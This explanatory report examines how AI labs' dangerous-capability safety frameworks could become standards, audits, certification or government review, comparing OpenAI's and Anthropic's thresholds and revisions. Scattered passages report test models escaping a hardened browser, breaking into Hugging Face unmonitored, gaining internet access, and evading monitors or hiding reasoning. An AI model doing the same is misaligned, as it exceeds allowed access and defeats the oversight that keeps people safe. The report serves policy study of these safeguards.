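# Turning AI Companies' Safety Commitments into Standards: Audits, Certification and Government Review of Dangerous-Capability Tests

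## What do AI safety frameworks promise, and what would it mean to codify them?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains advanced AI models lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and says what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Since then, lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies have proposed codification, which means turning a company's own commitment into a shared standard or a legal duty. Any such proposal must also specify who checks the testing.

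Frameworks cover a narrow range of risks. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes them as an extra layer of scrutiny, on top of ordinary risk management, for the most severe and large-scale harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, identifies the three dangers that come up most often: a model might help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. Companies deal with most other problems outside their frameworks. OpenAI, for example, handles political persuasion under its usage rules.

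### From a test result to a halt

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, or cause it on its own. The result matters only because the company has said in advance how it will respond. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework shows how test results connect to these planned responses.

OpenAI starts with a threat model, a written account of who might cause the harm and how an AI model would help them. From this it derives capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it owes stronger safeguards or a halt. In biology there are two:

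- A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools available in 2021. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
- It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches Critical if, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

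Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices build weapons, because that would mean having novices build them. As a stand-in, OpenAI's testers ask the model for sensitive information across five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life-sciences model, lists current tests of this kind, including open-ended questions about lab protocols and a set of virology troubleshooting problems.

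The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker would also try to get past refusals. They run it at its strongest settings with the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which weighs them along with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts or a study in a real laboratory.

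If the panel rates a model High in biology, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders. It must also have security controls that prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Staff write a second report on how well the safeguards work. The panel makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Critical, the obligations start earlier, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard for that level.

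OpenAI went through the Critical part of this procedure in the summer of 2026, for cyberattacks rather than biology. On August 7 it told Axios that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to write working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 newer flaws. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

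OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained it to refuse more requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions, and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026), just under four weeks after the first warning. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

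### Where the frameworks came from

METR proposed the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. According to the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined levels of capability, matched each with the safeguards it would need, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The UK government set out much the same scheme for the whole industry in a paper on emerging safety processes, with thresholds fixed in advance, specific measures at each one, and readiness to pause. OpenAI (2023) issued a beta version of its own framework on December 18.

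Most of the other large developers joined through a diplomatic route. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In it the company would:

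- assess the risks of its models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so.

The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so the definition shifts as the technology advances. They left each company to set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. The UK government (2024) announced that 27 countries at the same summit agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

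By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development, so even the basic parts are not universal. Companies also revise their promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached its ninth version by July 2026. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

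### Compliance and adequacy

A company complies with its safety framework if it does what the framework says, but the framework is adequate only if it is good enough to control the risk. A company can therefore comply fully with a weak framework, or break a rule in a strict one without putting anybody in danger.

The Seoul signatories distinguished between the adequacy of a framework and the company's adherence to it, and agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging each. Anthropic has a separate kind of review for each. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose. In some circumstances, it must give these to outside reviewers, who judge the strength of the reasoning and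 say where they disagree with the conclusions.

Astra raises questions of both compliance and adequacy. OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI says it paused or held back some training runs and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The compliance question is whether that satisfied the rule. Someone who checked only this could not determine whether refusing 91.5% of requests on a jailbreak test is enough for a model that can break into hardened systems.

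### Audit, certification and accreditation

In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information examines whether a company's safety claims are true. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage places audits among the most thorough outside assessments. In the least thorough, an assessor tries out the product through the same interface that customers use. A full auditor also looks at things like training data and internal documents. The audit produces a set of findings, which may be long and mixed.

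Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a company, a process or a model meets a standard. A certifier therefore needs a standard, whereas an auditor can check the company's own claims. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent.

A company can let outsiders evaluate its safety work without being certified. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They do not certify that OpenAI meets a common standard.

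### One promise, four steps

Proposals to codify AI safety frameworks can involve publishing a commitment, writing a common standard, having an outsider certify compliance, and having government review the testing. Governments and companies can do these in any order, or do one without the others. For example, a government can test models where no common standard exists. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves them to define the thresholds.

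Suppose a company promises to test its models before release for their ability to help with biological weapons. It breaks this promise if it skips the test, runs it late or misreports the result. It does not break the promise if a model does alarmingly well, because the test is meant to detect that ability.

When a company merely publishes a promise, it writes the rule, picks the tests, runs them and decides what the scores mean. Its own staff check that this happened. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach, and the company undertakes to investigate and take corrective action. At Anthropic, the board hears about such reports every quarter. Unless a law or contract sets other consequences, a breach leads only to whatever the company's leaders decide and, if it becomes known, bad publicity. The company can also change the promise. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy,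 and the company publishes each new version with a record of what changed.

People outside the company write a common standard, or at least help write it. They might work through an international standards organization. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) explains that experts develop such standards by consensus and recognized bodies approve them, and that one of these bodies, ISO, reviews its standards every five years. An industry body or a public authority could also write a standard. Brundage uses "standard" in this wider sense, for any detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough.

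Codifying the frameworks would mean settling questions that each company now decides for itself. A standard would have to specify which biological tests to run, on which version of the model, how much help is too much, and who is receiving it. It would also need a baseline for measuring that help. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind, in the wording that METR reproduces, uses a baseline without generative AI. Even "before release" needs a definition, because a company may use a model internally long before any customer sees it.

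A company can declare that it conforms to a standard without anyone else checking, and a standard by itself carries no penalty for violating it. Brundage treats incentives as something that has to be added separately, for instance through fines, insurance premiums or the conditions that governments and companies set when they buy AI systems.

Under certification, the standard's authors still write the rule, but an outside certifier asks for proof that the company followed it. For the biological promise, this would probably mean comparing the dates of the tests with the release date, confirming that the testers used a version of the model that did not refuse, and matching the published scores against the raw logs. If the records fall short, the certifier withholds the certificate or withdraws one it has already given. The consequences depend on who requires a certificate. A customer or insurer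 might turn the company away, a law might bar it from selling, or there might be no consequence. The accreditor can withdraw its recognition of a careless certifier. The certificate covers only what is in the standard, so a company could be certified after passing biological tests that are too easy.

In a government review, the state sets the terms, either by law or by agreement with the company, and officials do the checking. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Officials may read the company's biological test results or run their own tests on the model before the public can use it. Early arrangements were voluntary. At the Bletchley summit in the UK in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary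 safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

The consequences of breaking this promise depend on officials' powers. Under a voluntary agreement, they can complain to the company, or publish what they know if the agreement allows it. A legislature could also let them fine the company or block the model's release until someone has done the biological tests properly. Without the power to block a release, officials may find that the company never ran the tests and still be unable to stop it from releasing the model.

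## How much do the frameworks differ, and have companies kept to them?

Half of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contain all nine elements it looked for. Those six come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. All twelve companies say something about safeguards for released models, about accountability and about how they will update the policy. There is less agreement on how to test and when to stop:

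| Element | Frameworks that have it (of 12) | Companies that leave it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

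These counts are generous, because METR gives a company the same credit for a stated intention as for a firm rule. They are also a little out of date, because METR read version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

Some companies had no framework to compare. By METR's count, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a policy. Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu had promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in February 2025, but none of them was on METR's list of published policies ten months later. If the list is complete, they missed their deadline.

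The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and has little in common with a plan for catastrophes.

### The same danger under different rules

Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, so they are easiest to compare on that risk. The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with the April 2025 framework that OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026.

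| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower threshold | Significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, in making and using a weapon with catastrophic potential | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat |
| Upper threshold | A well-resourced team can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a new weapon | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a threat without human intervention |
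| Baseline | For the upper threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | For the lower threshold, the tools of 2021 |
| Tests | No "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide | Automated tests with preset scores, then closer study if needed |
| Company's duty at the lower threshold | Keep up its existing filters, access controls and security | Have safeguards in place before release, and security controls |
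| Company's duty at the upper threshold | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

The lower thresholds are similar, but at the upper one the companies have made quite different commitments for what could be the same model. OpenAI promises to halt. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model, but it doesn't promise to do so if other developers don't. It says it may still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

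Shared vocabulary can hide further differences. A science graduate would probably count as a "novice" at OpenAI and as a "medium-skilled actor" at Microsoft. In the wording that METR reproduces, Microsoft reserves one of its "Critical" triggers for models that make a known weapon much easier for a low-skilled person to build. OpenAI has no separate level for that case. Google DeepMind instead considers whether a model's help to groups with low to medium resources would add to the *expected* harm, at a severe scale, which requires estimating how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, as well as what the model knows. Two companies could therefore get identical test results and reach different conclusions, even if each correctly followed its own framework.

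### How outsiders have scored the companies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

The marks are low partly because the study compares AI companies with airlines and nuclear operators, which have had far more time to develop their methods. But the study also found that AI companies generally don't say what level of capability would make them pause development. METR counts eight of the same frameworks as having conditions for halting development. Both findings can be true if many of those conditions are too vague for anyone to know when they apply.

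Stelling's team scored what companies promised. The closest study of whether companies kept their promises covers an older set, the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, grades sixteen companies on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

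Wang's team could grade only what companies had made public. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and one that described its security well would score highly even if the description was wrong. So the study is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. It also doesn't show whether companies followed their safety frameworks. The most specific evidence on that question comes from the companies themselves.

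### What the companies have admitted

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy and listed four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its public page of revisions:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the old wording arguably required.
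- Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is surely true of the late tests. The weak testing techniques are more worrying, because they can make a model look safer than it is, and readers had only Anthropic's word that the effect was small. Anthropic responded by tracking such lapses and by relaxing the rules. For example, it extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

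OpenAI made its largest admission after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test in July 2026. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The problem looks more like inadequate monitoring than a failure to follow the framework, because the company had misjudged where the danger was.

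OpenAI's framework was incomplete when Astra, the later model, reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI therefore had to work out the required safeguards when it already had the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on August 7 it began pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

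OpenAI may well have followed the framework, but it wrote the controls, decided which work met them and judged the result. The public could see the announcements and the release date but could not check which training runs had stopped or whether the new controls covered the rest. OpenAI did disclose that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety restrictions.

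Other allegations remain unresolved. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led its preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Outsiders would need the test records to tell whether a shorter review was worse or just faster.

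### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic both tightened and loosened its framework in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work.

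In May, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard, the stricter protections it was then preparing, by narrowing the range of thieves the standard had to keep away from its model weights. The old text exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, it put the standard into effect for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

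The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The rewrite replaced this commitment, which did not depend on what anyone else did, with company plans and separate industry recommendations. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations.

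Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite also made the trigger for automated AI research harder to reach by removing the entry-level threshold. A model must now be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must roughly double, plausibly because of automation. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. However, the new policy has a separate threshold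 for AI systems that could plausibly sabotage the company using them, and this could apply well before a model can replace the whole research staff.

It is harder to say whether the upper threshold for biological weapons became stricter. The old threshold covered models that would substantially help a state program. The current one concerns help to a smaller group, such as one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, but the model must do more, standing in for a rare specialist through the whole process. The new wording also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it revised this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

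In other respects Anthropic has taken on more obligations. It must publish Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which it grades itself. METR has since reviewed one of the Risk Reports. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) presented these measures as improving transparency and accountability.

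### How OpenAI changed its framework

OpenAI's original framework graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical. The blogger thezvi criticized this and several other changes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepted that the two lower levels had no direct consequences, since OpenAI could release a Medium model anyway, but thought they helped people see how dangerous a model was becoming before it reached High.

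The same revision dropped persuasion as a category. The old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which Thezvi found unconvincing. An ability that extreme does seem capable of causing large-scale harm, though a company could reasonably want to keep ordinary political messaging out of a framework for catastrophes.

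AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include first confirming that the risks have really changed and announcing the adjustment publicly. Ten months later, Anthropic made competition a central reason for rewriting its own framework.

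But the 2025 version also introduced the separate report on how well a model's safeguards work, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

Changes to the frameworks in 2026 have mostly made them stricter. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which its more capable models use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

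In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went beyond this and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By then OpenAI had paused work again. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The repeated pauses are some evidence that OpenAI will accept delays for safety, but they also show that it was still discovering what its rules needed to cover.

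### Erosion or repair?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, judges this history more harshly. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments", but it does not list the commitments.

In their defense, the companies say they wrote the early rules before they knew enough to write good ones. OpenAI points out that it wrote its framework when models were much less capable than they are now. Anthropic concluded from its policy's first year that the policy needed to be more flexible.

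That defense works best where nobody could have followed the old rule properly. Anthropic's sixfold safety margin is a good example, because the company had no method that could measure it with confidence. The threshold for automating entry-level research is a partial example, because Anthropic could still make a judgment about it, but that judgment was becoming hard to justify.

It works less well where a company could have kept the rule but would have lost something by doing so. Anthropic understood what its old promise to hold back unsafe models meant, but changed it because it thought that keeping it could put the company at too great a disadvantage, and do too little good, if others did not stop as well. That might be correct, but it is an argument about competition, and ARI can fairly call the result a walk-back. The May 2025 change on insiders also fits ARI's description, because Anthropic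 narrowed the rule just before it would have had to meet it. Still, the original rule may have been unrealistic, since stopping a sophisticated insider is very hard.

Giving up an unconditional promise also weakens a company's incentive to build protections quickly. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, says that one goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that has said it will not train a more dangerous model without certain protections has a strong reason to develop them soon. Anthropic hopes that its public Roadmap will create similar pressure. By April 2026 it had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Those are useful, but launching a project is much easier than finishing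 it, and missing a Roadmap goal doesn't stop a model's release.

OpenAI's record is more mixed than ARI suggests. Dropping persuasion and adding the clause about rivals both loosened the framework. The 2026 monitoring rules are clearly stricter than what came before, although OpenAI adopted them only after a model had broken into another company's systems. ARI's phrase "worked around" could describe Astra, but the evidence is weak because the framework had left OpenAI to specify the safeguards for a Critical model. ARI gives no example for the third developer, presumably Google DeepMind.

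GovAI narrowly supports Anthropic's rewrite of its framework. Its researchers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. But they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting anything like the Risk Reports and Roadmap. They also note that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

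## Why turn company rules into common standards, and why not?

A company that writes its own safety rules can also weaken them when competitors press ahead. One remedy is to hold every frontier developer to the same rules. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for this in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They called self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to help create standards and make companies follow them. In their plan, developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups, and the best practices would become national and international standards, and eventually law.

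By summer 2026, the heads of the three leading developers had accepted much of this. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want bodies that set standards, certify compliance and can limit access to the most dangerous models. ARI wants the government to have final authority over the standards, and complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but Axios reports that officials privately consider a completely hands-off approach untenable.

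### What a common standard could fix

The main argument for a common standard is that safeguards can put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't adopt them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company didn't feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. If safeguards delay a model by two months, a company that adopts them alone loses two months to its rivals, but it loses much less ground if every company has to adopt them.

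Brundage adds that suspicion makes this worse, because a company that thinks its rivals are cheating has a reason to cut corners too. He believes this is already happening. Outside checks against a common standard could reduce the suspicion. They could also bring Anthropic's conditional commitments into force, because Anthropic currently has no reliable way to find out whether its rivals are following the same recommendations.

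All this depends on the standard covering the competitors that matter. Anderljung and colleagues worry that strict rules in one country could drive developers to another. They propose regulating which models people in a country can use, wherever the developer trains them. Foreign companies that want American customers would then have a reason to comply, but the rules would have little effect on companies that don't.

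A common standard would also stop a company from rewriting its own promise. ARI notes that developers retreated from their commitments with no external standard to stop them. People disagree about how firm those commitments were. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that Anthropic gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", and a reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them so more than a dozen times. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

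Governments can weaken rules too. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that policymakers had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. But a government that loosens a common standard usually does so in public and for every company at once, so no company gains an advantage by weakening its own rules alone. A greater danger is that a weak national standard replaces stricter state laws, so ARI opposes any federal override of state frontier AI laws unless the federal standard is mandatory, enforceable and independently checked.

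Common thresholds would make test results easier to compare, because the same result would lead to the same duties for every company. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching one of its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly didn't happen, partly because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had reached the threshold. With a shared threshold, people could still disagree about whether a model had reached it, but they would at least be arguing about the same threshold.

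Finally, people outside the industry, such as insurers, lenders and courts, need something to measure companies against. An insurer can't easily offer careful developers a lower premium until it has decided what "careful" means. Similarly, if someone sues a company over a disaster, a court may have to decide whether the company took reasonable precautions. Without a common standard, the most detailed rules available to judge a company by might be the ones it wrote for itself.

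A company that complied with a standard could also argue that it can't be at fault. ARI wants federal law to prevent this by specifying that compliance does not bring immunity or even a presumption against liability. This would protect victims but remove one reason for companies to seek certification voluntarily.

### The objections, and how well the replies work

**One objection is that the science is too young.** Dario Amodei of Anthropic used to hold a version of this view. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws because the risks weren't clear enough for precise rules. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) reports that by June 2026 he wanted mandatory outside audits and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's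 *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that, with AI advancing so quickly, "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

But tests can remain inconclusive even as the risk becomes clearer. Four months earlier, Anthropic had written that the science of evaluation could not give definitive answers about its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

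The most convincing reply is that a standard can specify what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic chose to apply its stricter safeguards in these cases. A common rule could require any company that can't show its model is below a threshold to protect it as if it were above. Companies would then pay for some safeguards they didn't need. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable at the level it has reached. At higher levels, the rule could amount to a ban if companies can't provide the required security. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

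**A fixed rule locks in today's methods**, which is a serious problem for capability testing. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best way to bring out a model's full abilities can differ a lot between models, and that the developer's own staff know the most about how to do it. A standard that listed the right techniques for one model could miss dangerous abilities in its successor. The usual reply is to keep the law general and put the details in documents that experts can revise quickly, but Schuett and colleagues warn that standards bodies can be slow, especially when they need consensus among many parties.

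**Once a company has met the standard, it may see no reason to do more.** Brundage's proposals offer a way around this, with several overlapping standards. The law could set a minimum, while insurers or military buyers ask for more. He admits it isn't obvious that insurance has worked well for cybersecurity, so the incentive from insurers may be weak.

The objection also assumes that companies are already doing more than a standard would ask. Stelling's team found that a framework combining the best existing practices would score well above any company's actual framework. A standard set at that level would improve every company's framework, even if no company went beyond it. But companies would probably have a say in writing the standard, and each could resist the parts it doesn't already follow.

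**Paperwork replaces judgment.** Schuett and colleagues warn that detailed rules encourage box-ticking and gaming, as in the Volkswagen diesel scandal, where software in the cars recognized an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer could similarly produce every required document without asking whether its model was safe. One remedy is for assessors to judge the company's whole argument for safety instead of checking for documents, but they must understand the subject well enough to disagree with the company.

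### Detailed rules or broad principles?

Several of these objections are really objections to detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues use road safety to explain how rules differ from principles. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers know in advance what it allows and the police can check it with a camera. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which drivers have to interpret and somebody has to judge case by case afterwards. For frontier AI, a principle might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while a rule might list the tests they have to run.

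They recommend starting with principles for most requirements and moving toward rules as knowledge improves, because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new, and companies have much of the expertise. They also think regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can design them. They still want companies supervised, and suggest that some regulators might even work permanently in the developers' offices, with the power to correct bad practices.

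The right level of detail varies by subject. Schuett and colleagues think governments can already be quite specific about what information companies must report. They would keep requirements for capability tests general, even in voluntary standards. For safety frameworks, they think a law could be at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul.

Nuclear power is a useful but limited precedent. US regulators began with detailed rules for reactors, which didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident and which many considered too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved toward principles. But the early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators know less than the industry, so starting with detailed rules is even riskier for them.

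ARI is more critical of principles, which it says "seldom make for useful legislative text". It wants clear standards and a defined procedure for restricting a model. Its concern is reasonable, because a company under commercial pressure will tend to find its own practices "acceptable". Schuett and colleagues recognize this problem, but they aren't sure whether it favors principles or rules. Companies can interpret a principle to suit themselves, but they can also look for loopholes in a rule.

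Some of their 2024 assumptions are also out of date. Anthropic has since built filters that block dangerous requests and answers about biological weapons, and says that some other companies have adopted similar ones. A rule requiring such filters on the most capable models would be much easier to write now. There has been no comparable progress on tests of whether a model crosses a biological threshold.

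### Standards for a process or an outcome?

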